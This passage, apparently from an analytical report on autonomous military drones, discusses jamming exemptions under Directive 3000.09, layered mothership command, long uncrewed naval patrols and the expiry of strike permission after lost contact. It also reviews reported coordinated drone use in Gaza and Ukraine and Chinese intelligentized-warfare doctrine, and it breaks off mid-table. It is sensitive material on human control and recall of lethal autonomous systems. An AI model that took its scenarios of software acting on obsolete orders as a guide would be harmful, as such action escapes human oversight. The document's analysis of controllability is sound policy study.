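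Taken one at a time, the drones in the launcher hunt would therefore fall under three sets of rules.

| Drones | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| Scouts and relay | Outside it |
| Jammer | Covered, but exempt from the senior review |
| Strike drones that select and attack targets themselves | Covered, normally with the senior review |

The jammer must still pass testing and a legal review, and its design must allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that existing reviews are enough to make non-lethal systems safe. Commanders can still require permission for each use of a system that is exempt from senior review. The U.S. Army's *101st Airborne Soldiers test electronic warfare tech with Infantry Squad Vehicle* describes a vehicle-mounted system that locates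 enemy communications and jams them "when authorized".

The exemption makes most sense for a brief burst against a military radar. The radar works again when the jamming stops, and three senior officials would have little to add. A launcher crew that coordinates by mobile phone is a harder case, because jamming the phone network around the launcher would also block emergency calls, and someone could die because an ambulance came late. Suppose people in that area normally make 40 emergency calls a day. A six-minute outage would block an average of one call every six missions. If the jammer had enough power to transmit for the full 90 minutes, it would block two or three calls per mission.

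Jamming a phone mast is a non-kinetic attack on equipment. Whether it is also "non-lethal" depends on whether the word covers only how the weapon works or also the consequences of its use. If it covers only how the weapon works, the jammer avoids the senior review however many people lose phone service. If it also covers the consequences, the exemption would be hard to apply, because almost any interference with communications might contribute to a death. It would be more workable to base the exemption on frequency. Jammers confined to military bands could keep it, while those able to block phones or civilian navigation would need the review. Commanders could also set a maximum duration before launch, since the number of lost calls depends heavily on how long the jamming lasts.

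The law of war applies whichever reading is right, and the directive requires the people who use these weapons to follow it. But they can weigh the harm to civilians only if they know that the jammer affects the phone network. A controller that counts only its own lost messages, as $F$ does in the formula above, would not warn them of this effect.

### Is it enough to approve the strike?

One view is that human judgement belongs at the point where someone may be killed. Sensors and relays only supply information, and commanders have always relied on scouts and signallers without directing them minute by minute. A supervisor who had to approve every turn a scout drone made would have less attention left for strikes. The supervisor can also refuse a strike if the evidence seems too thin.

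The opposing view is that whoever controls the evidence has already shaped the decision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets now counts as part of an autonomous weapon. Horowitz's own account of human judgement partly supports this view, because it calls for an "informed" human decision before the use of force. In the launcher hunt, the controller influences how well informed the supervisor is.

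The refusal argument works when a person can tell that something is missing. A person may refuse if a picture is blurred, but a sharp picture of a launcher doesn't show that the scout never looked behind the barn. A supervisor also can't refuse after the fact. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update of the directive, defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A supervisor can do neither for a drone beyond the relay's range, even though the directive doesn't apply to the relay itself, which is unarmed.

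Still, the second view goes too far if it treats every scouting decision as a decision about force. When the controller checks only 5 of 19 marked objects, the other 14 are not attacked, which may hurt the mission but doesn't expose anyone in those vehicles to a strike. The danger is greater when the schedule leaves out evidence against an attack or cuts the link needed to stop it.

Those two cases are specific enough for a rule. The software could block the release of a weapon unless a scout had checked for people near the target within the last minute and a recall order could still reach the strike drone. People could then leave the rest of the scouts' and relay's movements to the controller. The rule would reduce search time and prevent some attacks. If the one surviving scout spent four minutes watching each of four targets, it would leave about 13 more square kilometres unsearched. The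 jammer would also have to pause often enough for a recall order to get through.

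## Motherships and uncrewed ships: delegation through layers and over weeks

In the launcher hunt, one group controller stands between the commander and the drones, and the mission lasts 90 minutes. Armed forces also want drones that launch other drones, which puts more layers of software between an order and an attack. And they want uncrewed ships that stay at sea for weeks, long enough for the facts behind an order to change.

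### Four orders, a hundred drones

A mothership is a vehicle that carries, launches and sometimes directs smaller drones. If one person directs four motherships with 25 drones each, their span of control is formally four motherships but effectively 100 drones. If the person instead directed four controllers, each in charge of four such motherships, four orders would move 400 drones.

The person also sees very few of the decisions. If each of four motherships reassigns its 25 drones every five minutes, the software issues 1,200 assignments an hour based on four orders from that person.

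Layers also change how mistakes are spread. Suppose that each recipient of an order misinterprets it 5 per cent of the time. If the person sent the order separately to 100 drones, about five would get it wrong, and there is practically no chance that 25 would. If the order goes to four motherships, each commanding 25 drones, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one mothership misinterprets it and all its drones act on the mistake. The average is five misdirected drones either way, but with motherships the errors come in batches of 25. This assumes that the motherships err independently, but four copies of the same software might all misread the order in the same way.

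### How an order changes on the way down

Suppose the launcher hunt covers an area of 20 km by 20 km, and the commander's order is to keep the air defences there quiet until 06:00, using no more than eight strikes, so that helicopters can collect wounded soldiers.

Software at the command post assigns each mothership a quarter of the area. It also has to turn "quiet" into something a mothership can score, so it uses the number of launchers destroyed. Each mothership's controller then searches its quarter and assigns drones to launchers. One launcher has packed up and is driving away, so it no longer threatens the helicopters, but destroying it still adds to the mothership's score. The strike drone receives a position, a target profile and a time, but no information about the helicopters.

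Every program has worked as designed, but the first layer changed "quiet" to "destroyed", and no later layer had the information to correct it. If the last helicopter leaves at 04:00, the drones still have permission to attack for another two hours, even though the attack no longer serves its purpose.

To prevent this, the limits, the means of recall and the reason for the order all have to travel down with it. Each layer may tighten the limits but never loosen them. This is easy to check for an area, because each layer's area must lie inside the one above. A cap of eight strikes has to be divided among the four motherships, just as it would be among single drones, so each gets two. If each mothership copied the cap instead, the four could make 32 strikes.

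If the enemy shoots down a mothership, its 25 drones may have no other source of orders, which would make recall impossible. One safeguard is to have permission to attack expire unless someone renews it. Suppose permission lasts ten minutes at each layer. A mothership that loses contact just after a renewal can keep renewing its drones' permission for ten minutes, and the last renewal lasts another ten. The drones could therefore attack almost 20 minutes after the person lost control of them, and each extra layer would add another ten. To prevent this, each layer can pass down the time at which the permission given by the person expires, instead of starting a new period.

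The reason for an order is the hardest part to pass on, because a strike drone can do little with a sentence about evacuating wounded soldiers. But the drone can store the number of the order its task serves, so when the evacuation ends, one message can cancel every task that was part of it.

### Carriers that transport and carriers that decide

Most motherships so far have served as transport. DARPA's Gremlins programme set out to launch small drones from a large aircraft and retrieve them in mid-air, and in October 2021 a C-130 transport plane caught one in flight for the first time. The programme solved a mechanical problem. The C-130, which had a human crew, carried the drones but did not assign their tasks.

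China's Jiutian is a large uncrewed jet that first flew in December 2025. Chinese media say it can release a swarm of small drones, which makes it a transporter. It might also direct the drones after release, but being able to release them isn't evidence that it does.

Ukraine has used carriers in combat. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that small aircraft launched from uncrewed boats there have destroyed costly air defences, in raids like those commandos once made in inflatable boats. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, announced a carrier aircraft that could take two small attack drones up to 300 km, and said the attack drones could find their own targets. In that design the carrier extends the attack drones' range, and any choice of target happens on the drones after release.

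RUSI says that today's technology consists of one operator controlling several platforms, and that swarms have not appeared on Ukraine's battlefields on any meaningful scale. An American ground vehicle has launched 20 drones in a remote demining project, but this again shows only that the vehicle can carry and release them.

A carrier could take on decisions gradually. A boat that launches its aircraft early because an enemy patrol is approaching has decided the timing. If it also picks which aircraft goes to which radar, it has taken over the division of tasks.

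DARPA's AMASS project goes furthest, at least in its plans. Its call for proposals, *Autonomous Multi-Domain Adaptive Swarms-of-Swarms*, asked for a way to command different types of swarms in a common language, with more swarms and harder scenarios as the work progressed. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers ask industry to enhance unmanned vehicle swarms for enemy reconnaissance* (2023) dates the call to January 2023. The Defense Post's *Pentagon Plans Dynamic Drone Swarms to Penetrate Enemy Defenses* says the system would steer thousands of drones that could work without constant communications. The Debrief found that most of the details were secret, but thought the wording pointed to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

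AMASS would decide, because it is meant to direct groups that have their own controllers. The call also places it at "Theatre-level", and a theatre is the whole region of a campaign. Software that divided forces among missions across a theatre would work one level above mission-level autonomy. It is unclear from the published material how much of that division people would still control.

Companies advertise similar capabilities. L3Harris (2024) said that the Defense Innovation Unit had selected it to prototype a system that could operate hundreds or thousands of vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. The shipbuilder HII says the software on its Romulus vessel can command "swarms across domains", according to Marine Technology News' *U.S. Navy Selects HII USV to Advance to At-Sea Testing* (2026). If so, Romulus could become a mothership that also stays at sea for weeks.

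### Ships without crews

The Pentagon's Overlord project produced four uncrewed vessels before it ended in December 2021, and the Navy took them over early the next year. Its planners wanted ships that could run for 90 days without maintenance. A vessel that lost its link was to carry on with its mission, but an operations centre had to approve any attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) quotes a cost of about $370 million over three years.

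DARPA's No Manning Required Ship programme (NOMARS) built Defiant, a 55-metre ship with no provision for anyone aboard. It is meant to spend up to a year at sea without human intervention, with a target of 90 per cent reliability over that year, according to Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant*. Its voyages so far have been much shorter. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* records a voyage of more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days in September 2025, and another 1,000 by the end of that month. Engineers then spent the winter making the ship more reliable, and in late March 2026 it was in final acceptance trials for improved navigation and machinery software.

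Fuel also limits the year at sea. Naval Technology gives Defiant a range of 7,000 nautical miles. At about 9 knots, the average speed of its first voyage, Defiant would cover that distance in roughly 32 days, so a year of continuous sailing would take about eleven refuellings. Defiant has practised refuelling at sea with nobody aboard, using water instead of fuel.

Older vessels have seen more service. The Navy sent four uncrewed ships, including Sea Hunter and Seahawk, to the western Pacific in 2023. In 2026 Sea Hunter sailed more than 2,000 nautical miles by itself from Hawaii to San Diego, and Seahawk became the first medium uncrewed vessel to deploy with an aircraft carrier's group, according to their developer, Leidos, as relayed in Ocean News' *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC*. People still steer Seahawk at times. Plummer's *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains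 with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (2026), a Navy photograph from that April, shows a sailor operating it by remote control during training.

The Navy's plans for new vessels have changed repeatedly. In March 2026 it cancelled a competition opened the previous July and invited companies to submit designs that were nearly ready. Seven went on to sea tests. Naval Today's *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (2026) reports that Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic won agreements in September for ten vessels each, at an average of $40 million a vessel. The first should arrive before October 2027. ExecutiveBiz puts the planned fleet at 47.

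*Navy's Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) describes what the Navy asked for in March. Each vessel must be able to travel 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, which takes just over four days. It must stay inside some zones and out of others, and be able to keep operating after an order to stop all radio transmissions. The Navy would also like vessels that can carry out five days of pre-planned manoeuvres without a communications link. In the cancelled competition, it had asked for a control station that could run several vessels at once.

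The tests behind the September agreements covered perception, collision rules and a long mission, which are mostly the naval counterpart of flight autonomy. By law, contracts for such vessels must also require a demonstration, which may take place on land, in which the engines and electrical system run for 720 hours (30 days) without maintenance. The machinery could pass this test even if the vessel's instructions were weeks out of date. The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026) argues that a 2,500-mile voyage demonstrates engineering, while repeated work alongside other ships would begin to show how commanders can use a vessel when communications degrade.

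### Day 20

A hypothetical patrol with more permissive rules than Overlord's shows the problem clearly. Six uncrewed vessels spend 30 days patrolling a strait 1,500 nautical miles from their port, under an order that permits them to attack any of 12 listed warships that enters a marked zone.

If there is a 3 per cent chance each day of an event that should change the order, the order is still right 99.8 per cent of the time after a 90-minute mission, but only 54 per cent of the time after 20 days without contact. This probability depends on the time since a person last confirmed the order, so a vessel that heard from headquarters on day 19 is in a much better position than one that last heard on day 1.

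On day 20, the two governments agree to a ceasefire. Headquarters broadcasts the news, but the vessels are under radio silence. They can receive messages but not acknowledge them, so nobody ashore knows whether all six have stopped. A government that promises the other side an immediate halt may be unable to check that it has happened. The vessels also need a way to verify that the message is genuine, since the enemy would gain a great deal from faking one.

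The target list could also change while the war continues, for example because one of the 12 warships is now carrying wounded people protected by the law of war. If four vessels receive the new list and two don't, the six need a rule for resolving the difference if they later exchange lists. The safer rule is to apply a removal as soon as any authenticated copy arrives, because a vessel that misses a removal could sink a protected ship, while one that misses an addition only loses an opportunity to attack.

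If the vessels lose all contact, they cannot determine whether the cause is jamming, a broken satellite or a fault in their own aerials, so they need a default rule for what to do.

| Rule after losing contact | If a ceasefire has begun | If the war continues |
|---|---|---|
| Return to port | The vessels leave, late but safely | The enemy can clear the strait by jamming it |
| Hold position | No attacks, but their presence may break the terms | They use fuel and become easy to find |
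| Continue the mission | They may sink a ship in peacetime | The patrol works as planned |
| Continue the patrol but hold fire | No attacks, but their presence may break the terms | They keep watching, but listed ships can pass |

A vessel that turns for home when it loses its link is away for longer than the jamming lasts, because it has to travel back. At 10 knots, two days of jamming will leave it 480 nautical miles away when the link is restored, and it will need two more days to return, so the enemy will have had four days without it in the area.

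Whether holding position is cautious depends on how the vessel does it. The emergency stop on the Navy's list of desired features shuts down the engines and leaves the vessel adrift. A one-knot current would carry it 24 nautical miles in a day, twice the width of a country's territorial sea.

For permission to attack, the choice depends on how bad an obsolete attack would be. Let $q$ be the daily chance that the order becomes obsolete, $t$ the days since the last contact, $B$ the benefit of an attack under a valid order and $C$ the harm of one under an obsolete order. Attacking is worthwhile on average only while

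$$(1-q)^t\,B>\left[1-(1-q)^t\right]C$$

With $q$ at 3 per cent, permission should last about six days if $C$ is five times $B$, and about 38 hours if $C$ is 20 times $B$. If peace talks have raised the daily chance to 20 per cent, with $C$ still 20 times $B$, it should last only about five hours. A staff officer who enters "five days" because the vessel can manoeuvre for that long has in effect chosen a value for the harm of breaking a ceasefire, perhaps without considering it.

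It makes more sense to give each permission its own expiry. Permission to attack could end after some hours without contact, and permission to patrol after several days, when the vessel would head home. The March wish list includes five days of manoeuvres but leaves open how long permission to use force would last. The drawback of separate expiries is that an enemy who knows the rule can jam the strait until the attack permission lapses and then sail through.

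Self-defence complicates this further. Breaking Defense explained in 2023 that the rewritten Directive 3000.09 does not require senior review for some supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels by attacking equipment. An exemption for defence against sudden or massed attacks now also covers weapons whose supervisor is elsewhere, and the outlet reads it as letting such a weapon still fire if the network fails. Kallenborn told the outlet that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". Suppose a patrol boat approaches one of the six vessels two days after the ceasefire to find out why it is still there. On the vessel's sensors, this could look like the start of an attack. Exemption from review is not permission to fire, so the commander still has to decide before launch what a vessel may do when it is out of contact.

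### A ship's captain, or a ship nearby

People also follow outdated orders. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, went on fighting in the Philippines until 1974 because he thought leaflets announcing the end of the Second World War were an enemy trick. He stopped when his former commanding officer came to cancel the order in person.

Still, navies have long sent captains out of contact for weeks because a captain can work out what headquarters would now want. Merchant ships returning to the strait, or warships passing with their lights on, would make a captain doubt that the war was still going on. Designers could program an uncrewed vessel to look for such signs, but they would have to think of them beforehand, and the enemy could stage them. If a vessel is cut off for weeks with permission to attack, its software makes the choices a captain would make about risk and when to stop. This is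 a stronger reason to call the software's role command than the number of vessels in the group.

The Navy plans to handle this by keeping people close to the uncrewed ships. Gassler and Trinque (2026) told the Senate in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* that crewed ships "will assure command and control" of the uncrewed ones under the most challenging combat conditions. A destroyer in reliable contact can update their orders every few minutes. But the Navy also wants uncrewed vessels because it can spread them widely and accept more risk with them, and both take them away from the destroyer. Bradley Martin, a retired captain quoted in Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*, expected Seahawk's deployment to test whether such a vessel works best close in or over the horizon. The Navy's chief, Admiral Daryl Caudle, had said in February that the command structure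 for uncrewed systems was still unsettled.

Refuelling is a partial solution for the longest patrols because it brings a vessel alongside a crewed ship, where people can check its target list, replace its orders and confirm the change over a short link that is hard to jam. At 9 knots, Defiant would need to refuel about once a month. Monthly checks are frequent enough for an order to watch a stretch of sea, but permission to sink ships would have to expire long before the next check.

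## Reported use of coordinated drones in Gaza and Ukraine

Armed forces have used coordinated drones in war, but in much smaller groups and on much shorter missions than those planned for motherships and uncrewed fleets. The two best-known cases are an Israeli operation over Gaza in 2021 and Ukraine's use of software from a local company, Swarmer, since 2024.

### Gaza, May 2021

During 11 days of fighting in May 2021, armed groups in Gaza fired more than 4,000 rockets and mortar shells, some from launchers buried in schoolyards and gardens. According to The Times of Israel's *In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* (2021), the Israeli military sent small groups of quadcopters over southern Gaza, and each drone watched its own area. After a launch, other armed aircraft or ground units attacked the site.

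Many of the details come from an officer known only as Major "Mem", the commander of the previously secret paratroop company that flew the drones. The major told the Israeli news site Walla that the company had flown more than 30 sorties in which the swarms "collected precise intelligence and assisted other drones to carry out attacks".

The trade publication Defense Update reports that the swarms also carried out strikes and checked the damage, all within minutes, but that the company's command post assessed the targets before any attack. The two accounts differ on whether the swarms attacked anything, but neither describes drones choosing their own targets.

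There is also little evidence of a group controller. If each quadcopter watches one fixed patch, an officer can divide up the area on a map before take-off, and the drones never have to adjust to one another. The Times of Israel reported that the drones all communicated, but by Kallenborn's definition they would be a swarm only if they changed their behaviour as a result. Thor, a quadcopter from the drones' manufacturer, Elbit, can fly for 75 minutes, so a watch lasting several hours would have needed replacements. Knowing whether people or software arranged them would help show whether there was a group controller, but neither account includes this detail.

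Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone expert, told The Times of Israel that it was unclear whether this was the first attack by a drone swarm. Inbar uses the word "swarm" broadly enough to include light shows.

### How the claim grew

Abroad, the story spread largely through a report in New Scientist. Fox News repeated the report's suggestion that this might be the first use of a drone swarm in combat. A commentary, Defense One's *Israel’s Drone Swarm Over Gaza Should Worry Everyone* (2021), called it a world first for "a true drone swarm", without that qualification. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, the OECD's *Israel Deploys Autonomous AI Drone Swarms in Combat for the First Time* (2021), went further, saying that the drones were fully autonomous, attacked without human intervention after launch and killed numerous militants.

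Even the Israeli newspaper The Jerusalem Post quoted the science site IFLScience and mentioned New Scientist when it described the Israeli army's actions. The number of articles is therefore a poor measure of the strength of the evidence.

Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "first AI war", which Israeli military intelligence used for the whole campaign. According to The Times of Israel, the phrase arose from software that helped human analysts search satellite and aerial images for launch sites. IFLScience mentioned this software and the drones in the same sentence, so readers could easily assume that the drones picked the targets.

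Later Israeli use is hard to establish. Defense Update reported that the ground forces command wanted to convert every combat support company in the regular army to the new model within a year. But The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Swords of Iron*, on the Gaza war that began in October 2023, describes a simpler practice, in which each combat force has its own drone operator and a drone scans every space before soldiers enter. As of 2025, the military did not appear to have discussed swarming publicly since 2021, and some experts suspected technical problems. This silence is weak evidence either way, because the military also kept the 2021 operation secret at first.

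### Three drones and a trench

The fullest account of coordinated drones in combat is a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. It relies mainly on an unnamed Ukrainian officer and on Serhii Kupriienko, Swarmer's chief executive. Analysts told the Journal that they knew of no earlier routine use of swarm technology in combat.

Ukrainian forces began using Swarmer's software about a year before the report, first to lay mines and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. The officer's unit had used it more than a hundred times, usually with three drones. Other units had used it with up to eight drones at once, and the company had tested it with 25.

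A common mission is an attack on a trench by one reconnaissance drone and two bombers:

1. The operator marks a zone on the map and orders an attack on the enemy position there.
2. The reconnaissance drone searches the zone and, once it has found the position, maps a route for the bombers.
3. The bombers fly the route. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, describes them as large quadcopters that can each drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench.
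4. The drones settle which bomber releases its bombs and when. If one runs low on battery, the group adapts.

Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis from a Ukrainian military news site, adds that drones using the company's Styx system can divide scouting and attack roles among themselves and react to losses. The software's share of the six decisions is as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it, according to these accounts |
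|---|---|
| Intermediate goals | People set the pattern of searching and then bombing, and the software plans the route |
| Division of tasks | People choose the drones and their loads, and the software decides which bomber attacks |
| Timing | The software |
| Acceptable losses and risks | Not reported |
| Use of force on a given target | A person, but perhaps before anyone has seen the target |
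| When to stop | Not reported, except that the group adapts to a low battery |

This is a narrow kind of mission-level autonomy. With two bombers, there are only two options for which goes first. The timing matters more, because the trench can fill or empty within a few minutes.

The most important question is whether a person sees the trench before the bombs fall. The officer said that the operator gives the drones "the command to engage when it is spotted". This could mean that the operator waits for a picture before giving the order, or gives it at the start and the drones carry it out when they find something. Kupriienko's summary, "You set the target and the drones do the rest", suggests that the operator gives permission in advance. Swarmer also said that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger, which sounds more like approval on the spot, although a company could say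 this about either arrangement.

Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such systems, describe in *NATO Drones* a Ukrainian command centre where the operator confirms the target after seeing what the drones have found. They present the scene as typical and don't tie it to a particular mission. If their account is accurate, an operator who saw that the soldiers in the trench had surrendered could call off the attack. Nobody has reported that the software could detect a surrender by itself.

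### Crews, radio traffic and cost

The officer said a mission takes three people (a planner, a navigator and a drone operator) and would take nine without the software. That is a large saving for an army with fewer soldiers than its enemy, but the usual mission still has one person for every drone. The reports do not give the crew size for eight-drone missions. If the same three people could run them, there would be almost three drones per person.

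Bigger groups also produce more radio traffic. The officer said that at one stage the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. Three drones have 3 possible links between them, while eight have 28. This may be one reason units usually fly three, though the officer did not say so. However, short links between drones are harder to jam than a link to a distant pilot.

The software also makes each drone more expensive, and Ukraine, which produced more than 1.5 million drones in 2024, loses them in great numbers. The extra cost is easier to justify for a reusable bomber. If the additional equipment cost $500, it would add $25 per mission for a bomber that flies 20 missions, but the full $500 for a drone that destroys itself in its first attack.

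Experts disagreed about what to call these missions. Bob Tollast, a researcher at RUSI, told the Journal that they fell short of what many would consider a full swarm, which might mean hundreds of drones moving and reacting together. He said that even a small amount of autonomous teamwork would be impressive. Kallenborn's definition sets no minimum number of drones.

### A hundred thousand missions

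Swarmer reports far more missions than the officer described. In September 2025 Kupriienko said that Ukrainian troops had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the software, according to Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*. DroneXL reported a company figure of over 82,000 the following month. By February 2026 Swarmer was reporting more than 100,000. Fink and Westlake repeated that figure in September 2026 as the number of combat missions the software had "supported" since April 2024.

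Supported missions could include flights in which the software only helped one drone navigate through jamming, so they were not necessarily all swarm attacks. If all 70,000 operations had been swarm attacks, and other units had used the software about as often as the officer's did, about 700 units would have been flying them. It is hard to believe that analysts would have missed attacks on that scale until the Journal wrote about them.

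The total also seems to have stopped growing. Between October 2025 and February 2026 it grew by about 4,500 missions a month. At that rate it would have passed 130,000 by September, so either Fink and Westlake used an old figure or the software's use slowed.

Swarmer has a commercial reason to publish large numbers. It sold shares to the public in March 2026, and its prospectus included the mission count. DroneXL reports that the same document showed revenue of only about $640,000 over two years, along with $16.3 million in firm sales commitments. The count may still be accurate, but a breakdown by number of drones and type of task would be much more informative than the total.

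Fink and Westlake name two other products for coordinating drones, Nemyx from the software company Auterion and Altra from the German company Helsing, but give no combat record for either. Militarnyi shows Nemyx in a test in Germany in December 2025. Such a test can show that drones coordinate, but not how they perform against an enemy trying to jam them and shoot them down.

### Supplies for the front

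The clearest official description of group control in Ukraine concerns cargo drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) announced in November that the ministry and Brave1, the state-backed defence technology cluster, were expanding a system already in use at the front. The operator marks an area on the map, and the software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator sees them all in one interface, can switch between them with a click, and flies each one by hand only in the final minutes.

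The 108th Separate Assault Battalion, known as the Da Vinci Wolves, was among the first to use the system regularly. The ministry credits the system with doubling the battalion's deliveries within a month but gives no starting figure.

Having to fly the last stretch of each flight manually limits how much one operator can deliver. If that stretch takes three minutes, the operator can bring in at most 20 drones an hour, however many the software can route. Staggered take-offs would help, because drones that arrived together would have to wait in the air within reach of the enemy.

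The ministry also calls the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare, which is too strong. They don't need GPS, but they rely on secure communications, which a powerful enough jammer could still interrupt.

The software has a smaller role here than in the trench attack. It plans the routes, but the ministry does not describe it reassigning cargo when a drone is lost. People decide what goes where and control the final approach. This division suits deliveries because a mistake at landing could put the supplies in the wrong hands or lead the enemy to the position.

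### Large attacks without a group controller

Some of the largest and most damaging drone attacks of the Ukraine war needed no coordination between the drones. On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 quadcopters hidden in wooden sheds on trucks, whose drivers did not know what they were carrying. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* reports that Ukrainian operators piloted the drones remotely, and that onboard software took over if the signal lagged or failed. Developers had trained the software on pictures of the bombers so that it could find where a hit would do the most damage. Ukraine's security service claimed hits on 41 aircraft, and conservative counts put the number of bombers destroyed at a dozen or more.

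Militarnyi attributes the result to 18 months of planning. People had chosen the bases, brought the drones within range and set the time. If one drone failed, no software reassigned its target to another.

Identifying targets without continuous steering is a different ability from coordinating with other drones. Scientific American conflates the two when it treats the first as what makes a swarm more than a mass launch. A Spiderweb drone that lost its signal could complete an attack by itself, but it did not coordinate with the others. Swarmer's bombers do coordinate, though a person may still approve each attack.

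Mass attacks with Shahed drones rely on numbers. Each drone follows a route loaded before launch, and the basic version cannot send information back or receive a new course. A Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000, while a missile of similar range can cost more than $1 million, so an attacker can launch 20 or more Shaheds for the price of one missile. Russia sends hundreds at a time, mixed with decoys and at different heights, to use up Ukraine's interceptors. Some now carry the radio relays described earlier, but Militarnyi finds no public evidence that hundreds of Shaheds divide targets among themselves or reorganise an attack after losses.

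*In apparent world first, IDF deployed drone swarms in Gaza fighting* cites a 2018 simulation by a US officer, Major Sean Williams, in which 800 drones acting as a swarm destroyed more targets in two hours than 1,000 acting independently. By those figures, coordination is worth buying if it raises the price of a drone by no more than a quarter. If it costs much more than that, a country that can build thousands of drones a month may do better to build more drones without it.

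### The sceptics' case since June 2025

The day after Spiderweb, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded that neither side was using drones with artificial intelligence at scale. The American think tank cited failures at tasks much simpler than coordination. Footage from early 2024 showed a Russian Lancet drone lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer said that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise a target 500 m away. Both armies had turned to drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which are cheap to make and immune to radio jamming.

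Yet the same assessment includes a claim by a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones of a new type a day, in test groups of two to six. That would be 5 to 25 groups a day. Each drone reportedly carried a 3 kg warhead, selected its own target and did not need an operator's approval for the final strike.

The drones had wings in different colours so that they could recognise one another, which would allow them to coordinate by sight. But the colours may only have helped them avoid collisions, and the report does not establish that the drones divided up targets. If they did, they combined group control with the choice of whom to attack. The accounts of Swarmer's missions leave it unclear whether its drones did the same.

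The institute missed Swarmer, whose software Ukrainian units were already using, but its judgement about scale has proved more accurate. In August 2026 Militarnyi found that neither side was yet waging swarm warfare at scale, and that groups of three, eight or even 25 drones remained a tactical tool. The ministry's cargo flights, announced in November, extend group control to a new task but do not change that finding.

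The assessment has become outdated faster for single drones. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and attack targets without an operator. Such drones do not need a group controller, but without one, several may select the same building.

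## Chinese drone swarms and the idea of intelligentized warfare

China has fought no war since small drones became common weapons, so its drone groups have no combat record to compare with Ukraine's. The public evidence is mainly military articles, procurement documents and footage on state television. Much of it concerns software that would plan attacks and direct other machines. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, treats such software as central to future war.

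### From informatized to intelligentized war

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the American research organisation RAND, describes the three stages into which the PLA divides its modernisation. Mechanization supplies modern weapons in large numbers. Informatization connects them, so headquarters and other units can use the data each produces. Intelligentization adds artificial intelligence to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the armed forces, named the three stages in 2020 as the way to a world-class military by mid-century.

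In an informatized version of the launcher hunt, a scout's picture would reach an officer's screen within seconds, and the officer would choose which drone attacks the launcher. In an intelligentized version, software would choose the drone, and the officer would approve the choice or set limits on it beforehand.

The idea of intelligentized warfare entered official texts gradually. Informatization had shaped PLA thinking since the 1990s. *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare* (Yatsuzuka, 2019) quotes that year's white paper on a trend towards "intelligent, stealthy or unmanned weaponry". According to *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025), a 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University then made intelligentized warfare the main model of future conflict.

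The textbook did not settle what the term meant. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, wrote that the PLA had adopted neither a definition nor a formal plan, and that its theorists were not authoritative. One of those theorists expected *Star Wars* to "become a reality". CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) also describes a continuing debate.

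Some of this writing gives machines a very large role. A Stanley Center paper (2020) argues that people must rely on autonomous systems to fight in cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Major General Zeng Haiqing of the PLA has described combat systems that can see, understand, learn and think, and so shorten the time between observing a target and attacking it.

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 PLA-affiliated articles from January 2024 to July 2025. Many concerned the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, and how several machines could share those steps. The articles contained little discussion of AI acting outside human control or of escalation, although some PLA writers had raised both dangers in 2023.

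The PLA's own newspaper, *PLA Daily*, reserves the final decision for people. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted the newspaper's articles that explicitly leave the decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander, and found that they rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so the proportion that made this point rose only slightly. The newspaper publishes nothing without official permission, so the counts show the PLA's authorised position, which may differ from what its officers believe.

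Procurement documents are a better guide to what the PLA wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, covering command, intelligence and targeting. A request shows that someone in the PLA wants a system, but not that anyone has built it.

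### What Chinese displays have shown

The state electronics company CETC is behind several of the best-known displays, and most of the details come from the company or state media. *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm* (Hively, 2026) reported that the newest large display took place underwater.

| Date | Drones | What the display showed | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
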